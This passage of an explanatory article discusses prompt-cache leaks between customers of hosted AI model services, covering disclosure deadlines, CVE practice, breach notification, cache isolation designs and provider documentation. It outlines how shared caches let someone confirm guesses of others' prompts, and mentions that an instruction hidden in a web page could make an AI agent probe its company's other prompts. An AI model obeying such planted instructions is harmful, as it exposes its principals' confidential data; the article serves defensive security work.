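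Fahey contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025, two days after starting the tests, so the message could have described only early results. Fahey sent a draft of the paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, which was private at the time. Fahey sent an invitation and heard nothing more before presenting the paper at a workshop on 21 May 2026, 160 days after sending the draft. Other researchers found accounts still sharing caches through OpenRouter that summer.

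OpenRouter's silence could mean that it missed the invitation, started work without telling Fahey, or decided that the sharing was acceptable. Fahey's account mentions no deadline, so OpenRouter may never have had one. If the first message had set the 90-day deadline that many researchers then used, it would have expired on 12 February 2026.

Setting a date also helps the researcher decide when to try somebody else. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. If a software maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the disclosure deadline expires. An ordinary tester can do the same. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, helps researchers reach companies that don't answer.

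Fahey could also have contacted the providers, but describes contacting only OpenRouter. The paper argues that gateways and providers share responsibility for the leak. A provider can't fix the gateway's software, but the gateway is one of its large customers and may answer it even after ignoring a student's email.

### Whether to release the test code

Both studies released their code and data. This lets customers repeat the test and lets a provider check its repair with the same measurements that exposed the leak. But the code can also be used for probing.

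That risk is real but small, because the four-request test is simple enough to write from a short description. Withholding the code would hinder honest customers more than a determined spy. A tester can still limit the release to a program that generates its own random strings and accepts no other text, which is enough for a self-test. Anyone competent could change that, but they would have to do so deliberately. Lists of companies' templates, or a program that tries many guesses automatically, would help a prober much more and add nothing to a self-test.

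Publishing code before the leak is fixed is harder to justify. When OpenRouter asked for Fahey's code, a private invitation was a sensible response because it gave the company the evidence without making the code public.

### Checking a repair from outside

Unlike a company that installs its own gateway software, a customer of a hosted service can't apply a patch, read what changed or compare the old version with the new one. In an article on Microsoft's cloud flaws, Security Point Break (2026) observes that defenders can only audit logs, review configurations and trust the vendor's fix.

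Specialists have the same difficulty. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, often exchanges several messages with a company before they agree whether a flaw is fixed. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that reaching agreement is particularly difficult when the company doesn't ship the code to users or make it public. Project Zero will still track fixes, but its publication dates no longer depend on them.

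A fix for a cache leak is easier to check than fixes for many other flaws in hosted services, because the tester can rerun the original test. The retest needs the same route and controls as the first test, but more trials. The positive control, which uses a single account, is essential. If the provider has only stopped reporting cached tokens, neither the two-account test nor this control will find any hits, even though the sharing continues. The control's failure shows that the result is inconclusive and that the tester has to use timing instead. The tester should also try another model or route, in case the company repaired only the one in the report.

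In the original report, the tester should ask the company for permission to retest and for the dates when the sharing began and ended. A retest can't establish either date, and other customers will need both to work out which of their prompts were exposed.

### Public identifiers for hosted flaws

Security teams track flaws using CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers. Each is a public number for one flaw, such as CVE-2026-14934, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The system developed around software that customers patch themselves. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022) explains that a rule added in 2019 allowed identifiers for cloud flaws that customers or other companies had to act on. If a provider could fix a flaw alone, its customers might never hear of it.

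Microsoft and Google have since gone further. Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would issue identifiers for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. SecurityWeek reports that Google Cloud adopted a similar rule, with a tag to mark flaws that need no customer action. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list a recent failure of separation between tenants, CVE-2026-14934, a critical flaw that could have let an attacker take over another tenant's code repository. Google had already dealt with it, and customers didn't have to do anything.

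OpenAI is less willing to issue identifiers. It can issue them for its own products, but its November 2025 policy is to "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). It issues them mainly for software it distributes, and only for important, exploitable flaws. Misconfigurations don't qualify. A shared prompt cache is a server-side issue, so a tester who reports one to OpenAI shouldn't expect an identifier.

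Microsoft and Google might not assign a public identifier to a cache leak, because both reserve these identifiers for critical flaws. A leak that only confirms guesses would probably be rated below critical, even though confirming a merger or diagnosis could do serious harm. A leak in an open-source gateway is more likely to get an identifier, since operators install that software and can change it. The same design flaw could therefore have an identifier when it is in software a company installs, but not when it is in a service the company rents.

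Customers can sometimes act on a cache leak even after the repair, for example by checking what they sent while the cache was shared. That is a reason to list such leaks, although a long list of minor hosted flaws that customers can't act on may distract them from those they can. If the company won't issue an identifier for the leak, the tester can ask for a dated notice in the company's documentation. If it won't do that either, the tester's own publication may be the only record.

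### OpenAI as recipient and as reporter

OpenAI has different rules for the reports it receives and the reports it sends. It asks outsiders who report a flaw in its systems not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. It offers to agree a timetable for publication only after a fix or a sufficient mitigation is in place. Its 2024 bounty rules were more specific and set a target of authorising publication within 90 days of a report.

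When OpenAI finds a flaw in another company's software, it also reports the flaw privately first and usually publishes only with that company's consent. But it reserves the right to publish without consent if, for example, the company doesn't respond, is unlikely to act, or hasn't acted diligently enough. It can also take the finding to government agencies or other coordinators.

Neither policy sets a firm deadline, and both leave important decisions about timing to OpenAI. If OpenAI kept an outside researcher waiting, the researcher would have no equivalent right under its inbound policy, but could fairly cite the outbound policy as evidence of what OpenAI considers reasonable. By that standard, Fahey had good grounds to publish, because OpenRouter had stopped responding and its users had an interest in knowing that they could protect themselves by supplying their own credentials.

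### Who should warn customers

The company with the list of affected customers should warn them. That is the provider if the leak is in its own service, but the gateway's operator if the leak is in a gateway, because the provider may see only the gateway's account. The tester has neither company's list and can reach the other customers only by publishing the finding.

A direct message is better than a changed line in the documentation, which few customers will notice. Microsoft already has a channel for messages about flaws, and its *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities* explains where cloud customers can find them. A useful message about a cache leak would give the dates, the affected models and routes, and any setting that customers should change.

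The tester may also need to warn its own clients. A law firm that sent client documents through the shared cache might owe those clients an explanation under its contracts or professional rules. A provider's request for confidentiality doesn't cancel a legal duty to notify, so the firm should seek advice before agreeing to stay silent.

### When a leak is a notifiable breach

A leak demonstrated only with random letters isn't in itself a personal data breach under the GDPR. A breach requires a security failure that leads to something happening to personal data, such as unauthorised disclosure or access. A controller must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring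 reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which rule applies.)

A clinic faces a difficult decision if it learns that its referral letters passed through a shared cache for six months. It can't see whether anybody tried to guess their contents. The gateway can look for cache hits between accounts, but most will be innocent, such as two customers using the same coding assistant. An account that repeatedly sent the clinic's standard form with different names or diagnoses would be much more suspicious. If the gateway finds such an account, the clinic probably has a breach to report. If it finds none, the clinic should write down why it decided not to notify. If the gateway kept no usable records, the clinic needs legal advice, because the lack of evidence is then little reason to think nobody looked.

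Under the GDPR, a company that handles data on another company's behalf must report a breach to that company without undue delay. A provider would normally tell the gateway it has a contract with, the gateway would tell the clinic, and the clinic would decide whether to tell the regulator and its patients.

If a semantic cache gives a tester another clinic's patient letter, a disclosure has already occurred. The tester can reduce the consequences by confirming in writing who saw the letter and that they have deleted it. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, a trustworthy recipient can lower the risk to the people concerned. Under American health-privacy rules, it also matters who received the data, whether they viewed it and what anyone did to limit the harm. US state laws vary, and many apply only to listed kinds of data, such as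 a name together with a social security number.

### Fixed deadlines now that AI finds flaws

A deadline for publishing a flaw stops a company from delaying a repair indefinitely, but it can also mean the flaw becomes public before it is repaired. For years, 90 days was a common compromise. Several organisations have reconsidered it because AI now helps both researchers and attackers find flaws faster. The table shows three current policies for reporting flaws in other people's products.

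| | Time before publication | Extra time | If the other company is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Only in rare cases | Publishes on the same date |
| Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 14 days on request if the company is making progress | Aims to bring in a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |
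| OpenAI | No fixed period | Case by case | May publish |

The main argument for shorter disclosure deadlines is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders are increasingly discovering the same flaws, and argues that a 90-day wait was based on the assumption that this was unlikely. A case from May 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, supports the argument. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but others had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

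Even a hint about a leak may be enough for someone else to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned. This makes partial announcements riskier. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) describes the team's decision to name the company and product within a week of each report, without technical details. If a researcher known for cache audits published such a notice about a cache leak, a prober would learn almost everything from it.

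The companies that receive Project Zero's reports told Silvanovich that abruptly shortening the deadline would expose users while the companies were still improving their repair processes. They also said that strict deadlines could push the team's reports ahead of worse flaws from other sources, and that companies that couldn't meet the deadlines might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in stages. A small gateway under a strict deadline might likewise rush to repair a leak that only lets an attacker confirm guesses, while a flaw that exposes whole prompts waits.

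OpenAI left its timetable open for a different reason. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company expected AI to find more complicated flaws, which might need more time and collaboration. It has since become less certain. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI drew up a plan for critical flaws in widely used software after a two-month response to flaws in the programming language PHP, and that in this plan it asks maintainers and researchers how long the disclosure period should be.

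Much of this evidence concerns software that attackers can download and study. AI gives them less of an advantage against a hosted service, because they can't read its code or compare it before and after a repair. But they don't need the code to find a cache leak. The method has been public since the 2024 audit, and an AI agent could run it in minutes.

Other features of hosted services favour a short, fixed deadline. Only the provider and perhaps a gateway need advance notice, whereas a flaw in PHP affects many distributors and hosting companies that need time to prepare. The provider can often stop the leak temporarily by turning off the sharing while it builds a better solution, though this makes the service slower and more expensive to run. Customers may also be able to protect themselves, but only once they know about the leak.

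For most cache leaks, 45 days is a reasonable initial deadline for a repair, with an extension if the company can show progress. If the company misses the deadline, the tester should publish the affected routes and the steps customers can take, but leave out anything that would help someone guess particular prompts.

If the company fixes the leak, the tester has little reason to wait long before publishing. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch so that users have time to install it, but a fix to a hosted service can reach every customer at once. The tester can publish once a retest finds no leak on the affected routes and the provider confirms that the fix covers every customer.

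## What can providers do to make probing unnecessary?

A provider can stop customers from detecting one another's prompts by separating their caches, hiding the effects of sharing, or storing nothing. It can also publish who shares a cache and give customers a way to check. Each option uses more computing power, slows the service, or costs money.

### Separate caches

The simplest protection is for the provider to match each prompt only against earlier prompts from the same user, organisation or project. With a narrower group, fewer people can detect a hit, but the service repeats more work it has already done for somebody else.

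Estimates of how much separation reduces performance vary widely. Sun and Xiao found that, near full load, a service with a separate cache for each account handled 94.5% as many requests as one that shared everything. Pennas and colleagues found that their own system, CacheSolidarity, which allows some sharing, reused up to 70% more stored work than separate caches for each user and cut delays by up to 30%. The CacheSolidarity figures are best cases, and the two studies used different workloads and groups, so they don't contradict each other. Separation reduces performance most where many users each send the same long opening only once or twice.

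CacheSolidarity saves computation by isolating only suspicious text. It flags prompt openings that several users send and restricts their further reuse. This should hinder someone who reconstructs a prompt a few words at a time, but someone who correctly guesses a whole document in one attempt may learn that it is cached before the system reacts. CacheSolidarity also turns isolation on only when cache hits are noticeably faster than misses. At busy times, when that gap disappears and isolation is off, a service that reports cached tokens would still reveal hits.

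Providers could also add random delays to replies, but *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) favours separate caches for each user as the more practical baseline. Separate caches prevent cache hits between users, whereas random delays only make them harder to detect. Users still benefit from the caching of their own earlier prompts, which matters most in long conversations.

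Even a cache shared only within one organisation may be shared too widely. Sun and Xiao point out that an AI agent sends requests nobody has reviewed, and that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could make it probe its own company's other prompts. Somebody who steals an API key could do the same. Sun and Xiao therefore propose isolating every request by default and letting customers name the groups that may share a cache.

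### A secret value in the cache key

A provider can keep customers' caches separate on shared machines. Serving software finds stored text by a label computed from the prompt. If the provider adds a different value, called a salt, to that computation for each customer, identical prompts from two customers get different labels and never match. Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Architecting secure prompt caching*, compare the salt to an invisible first word on every prompt.

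Addagada argues that cache labels should include a value derived from the customer's authenticated identity, and objects that three common serving engines, vLLM, SGLang and LMCache, compute labels from the text alone. vLLM does accept with each request a salt, an extra value that goes into the label, but operators have to set this up. They should choose the salt themselves or combine a customer's chosen salt with that customer's identity. Otherwise, a customer who learned another's salt could use it to join that customer's cache.

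A salt that the provider knows doesn't protect customers from the provider. Verma and Servan-Schreiber work on Tinfoil, an inference service that promises its customers privacy even from Tinfoil. Its software creates a secret on the customer's machine and sends it encrypted to a sealed area of the server, which combines it with the customer's identity to form the salt. This prevents Tinfoil from testing guesses against the customer's cache. Customers who neither use Tinfoil's software nor supply a secret get a salt based on their API key, which protects them from other customers but not from Tinfoil. This account comes from the company, not from an outside test.

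Companies that build applications can do something similar without the provider's help. NVIDIA suggests putting an unguessable session identifier near the start of each prompt, after the application's standing instructions. Those instructions therefore remain shared and detectable. A company that considers them confidential should put the identifier first and accept the extra cost.

### Making a hit look like a miss

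Sun and Xiao's system, Isonomy, keeps one cache for all customers but delays the reply when a request uses cached text from outside its group. It sends the reply only when it would have been ready without the cache hit.

That moment is hard to work out because the slower version of the request never runs. The system first decides which machine would have handled the request if nothing had matched. It then either predicts how long the work would have taken and slightly randomises the release time, or reserves the time the hit saved and fills it with other customers' work. Token counts and bills must also show a miss, or they would reveal the hit.

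On eight machines, someone timing a single reply could tell a cache hit from a miss at most 53.5% of the time, versus up to 99% without protection. The prediction method kept 98.4% of the capacity of unrestricted sharing, more than separate accounts did in the same study. It raised the 90th-percentile delay by at most a quarter of a second.

The provider gets most of the benefit from hiding a cache hit, because it does less work while the customer still pays the full price and waits the full time. The protection also works only if other customers cannot notice the freed capacity. Sun and Xiao found no sign that customers could notice it on three commercial services, but a small gateway with a few machines would need its own test.

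### No caching at all

A provider can prevent cache leaks by not caching anything, but replies then start later and cost more. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* says caching can cut the cost of input by up to 90%. Agents especially depend on caching because they resend a growing conversation at every step. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, who says that caching makes such products feasible and that the team declares an incident when too few requests hit the cache.

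Turning caching off for a few sensitive requests is more realistic. On OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards, a customer can select explicit caching and then mark nothing for storage. The cloud company Heroku lets customers disable caching for a single request, but Microsoft offers no way to opt out for OpenAI's models on Azure. Omitting the cache settings doesn't always prevent caching. According to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*, Bedrock can try to reuse prompts automatically without them, including for Anthropic's models.

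### What OpenAI's prompt_cache_key guarantees

A company that serves many clients from one OpenAI account can attach a different prompt_cache_key to each client's requests. Fahey, who tested an older model in late 2025, called the key a routing hint. It influenced which server handled a request, so clients with different keys often reached different servers and did not hit each other's cached prompts. This separation was not guaranteed, because there are more possible keys than servers, so different keys could lead to the same server.

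Such collisions often happen by chance. If a service spread keys evenly over 20 servers (an invented number), two clients would have a 5% chance of sharing one. Among ten clients, the chance that at least two shared a server would be about 93%. Busy periods mix clients further, because OpenAI sends some requests elsewhere when traffic exceeds about 15 requests a minute.

OpenAI's guide has since changed. As of 23 November 2026, it describes the key as separating cache reuse between groups of requests. For models before GPT-5.6, the key still helps with routing. For newer models, OpenAI handles routing itself and recommends the key for "separate cache accounting".

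OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* warns that changing the key can produce a reported miss "without a physical cache miss". The service may therefore reuse another client's stored work while reporting no reuse and charging as if there were none. This removes the easiest way to detect a hit, but a timing test is still needed to show whether the reply arrives sooner. So Fahey's warning that the key doesn't guarantee isolation still holds, although his description of how the key works is out of date for the newest models.

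Separate keys can also be expensive. Suppose ten clients each send one request with the same long instructions, and writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price while reusing it costs a tenth. With a shared cache, the company pays 2.15 times the normal price of processing the instructions once. With separate keys it pays 12.5 times that price, more than the 10 times it would pay without caching. If each client sends ten requests before the cached entries expire, the company pays 11.15 times that price with a shared cache, 21.5 times with separate keys and 100 times without caching. Separate keys therefore suit regular clients better than occasional ones.

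### What companies now document

The table shows the cache scope that major services publish, based on guides from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic and a product page from AWS.

| Service | Who shares a cache | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own platform | One organisation, within one processing region | 23 November 2026 |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | One Azure subscription | Undated |
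| Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | 22 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's models on Google Cloud | One organisation | 22 November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account, according to AWS; one organisation for Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic | Undated (AWS); 22 November 2026 (Anthropic) |

Some of these statements leave gaps. Microsoft's promise not to share between subscriptions appears under in-memory caching, which Microsoft doesn't support for models newer than GPT-5.4. The promise may well cover the longer-lasting cache that those models use, but a customer should ask Microsoft. On Bedrock, "account" and "organisation" may not mean the same thing, since a company can group several AWS accounts into one organisation. Anthropic's statement about Google Cloud covers only Anthropic's models, not Google's own Gemini models.

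As of 27 October 2025, Anthropic promised in its guide only to keep organisations separate from each other. By November 2026, it also promised to keep workspaces separate on the platforms in the table. The change probably came in 2026, but Anthropic didn't mention it in its release notes from August 2025 to mid-April 2026.

The change gives companies a practical way to separate their clients. Anthropic's *Workspaces* lists a default limit of 1,000 workspaces per organisation, which customers can ask to raise. The default is ten times the figure Sun and colleagues gave in their study of gateways. It is enough for a company with a few hundred clients, but not for a gateway with a million users. An organisation's own administrators also automatically have access to all its workspaces.

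Gateways, including OpenRouter, tend to explain how to use caching more fully than they explain who shares the cache. DigitalOcean's *Release Note*, last checked on 20 August 2026, announces automatic caching for eligible Anthropic requests and a way to opt out. Heroku caches an application's standing instructions and tool descriptions but not users' messages. This protects what users type, but the standing instructions are often the text a competitor could guess.

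### Evidence that involves no other customer

A provider can lend customers two test accounts in separate organisations, plus a third in the same cache group as one of them. Cache hits should occur only between the two accounts that share a group. Customers could then run a full self-test without opening extra accounts or arguing about whether the contract allows them. The provider might put test accounts on different machines from ordinary customers, even unintentionally, so customers should be able to use their normal account in place of one of the test accounts.

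Anthropic's customers can already do part of this inside their own organisation. Every successful reply identifies the workspace that handled the request, so a tester can confirm that two API keys belong to different workspaces.

Cached-token reports are easier to use, but a count of zero proves less. It may mean that the caches are separate, that only the counts are separate, or that caching isn't working. In the forum post *Prompt Caching Is a Core GPT-5.6 Feature*, a customer reports cache hits of about 96% through one Azure interface and none through another, with the same model. Anyone who tested only the second could have mistaken a malfunction for isolation. Providers could prevent this confusion by stating whether the count reflects reuse or only billing.

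Independent audits with published methods let other people repeat the work and dispute the result. An audit also has to name the model it tested, because caching can differ between models from the same provider. On both Azure and OpenAI, Gu and colleagues found customers sharing a cache for an embedding model but not for the chat model GPT-4o mini. An auditor with inside access could also read the code that computes cache labels and confirm that each label includes the customer's identity. The next software change could make that result outdated, so the provider should rerun a paired test after each change and publish the outcome.

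A contract can give a customer the right to demand such evidence. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must allow and contribute to audits, including inspections. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to secure audit rights over technology suppliers that support their critical functions. It also lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other clients' rights. This option suits a shared cache, because an inspector who browsed real entries could expose the prompts the audit is meant to protect. A paired test, a code review and records with the text removed would be safer ways to give the customer evidence.

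A right to audit the provider produces evidence only if someone uses it, and a small customer may never get that right. A more limited clause could state who shares a cache, require notice before the provider shares it more widely, and allow customers to test their own accounts with random text. The customer would then have a remedy if the provider's statement was false.

### Does a security certificate cover timing leaks?

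A general security certificate usually isn't evidence about whether a prompt cache leaks. ISO/IEC 27001 certifies that a company has a system for managing security risks. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the controls a company has described, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Either could cover timing leaks if the company identified them as a risk, but neither specifically requires testing for them. Azure had long held both when Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that its customers shared a cache.

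A customer who receives a SOC 2 report should check that the system description includes the prompt cache and that the report includes a test of separation between customers. A report that covers only passwords, encryption and staff access may be sound, but it does not show whether another customer can detect a prompt.

### Would more disclosure help attackers?

Publishing some details of how a cache works would help attackers. NVIDIA warns that knowing how a cache discards old entries can help an attacker work out how recently or how often somebody used a prompt. Many caches remove the entries that have gone unused the longest, so an attacker who knows this could also fill the cache and see which entries remain.

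Anyone with two accounts can easily discover how widely a provider's cache is shared, so keeping this secret mainly disadvantages customers who don't run tests. If the scope is narrow and the provider publishes it, attackers will learn that guessing at strangers' prompts is pointless. If the cache is global, publishing that does point attackers to a weakness, but customers need to know about the risk before they can respond by turning caching off, changing their prompts or choosing another supplier. A provider with a global cache should fix the sharing before publishing if it can do so quickly, and otherwise tell customers promptly.

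A good design also stays safe when outsiders know how it works. Tinfoil has published how it chooses a server for each request. The choice depends on two secrets, one held by the customer and one by Tinfoil, so reading the description doesn't let anyone direct a request to a server they pick. Providers can likewise publish who shares a cache, how long entries last and how to opt out, while keeping the number of servers and the current load private.

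### A claim that a tester can check

For a statement about data isolation to be useful, the provider has to specify the model, the platform, the group that shares a cache and the date, and explain what the token count measures. If the provider promises only that customer data is "isolated", a tester can't tell which result would contradict the promise.

Anthropic's current guide is specific enough to test. If one workspace on Anthropic's own platform sends a random string, repeating it from the same workspace should produce a cache hit, and repeating it from another workspace should not. A hit from the other workspace would contradict the documentation. On Bedrock, the same hit would be consistent with Anthropic's statement, and the company using the service would have to decide whether to accept that sharing. The tester can write down both predictions beforehand and check them using only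 their own text.
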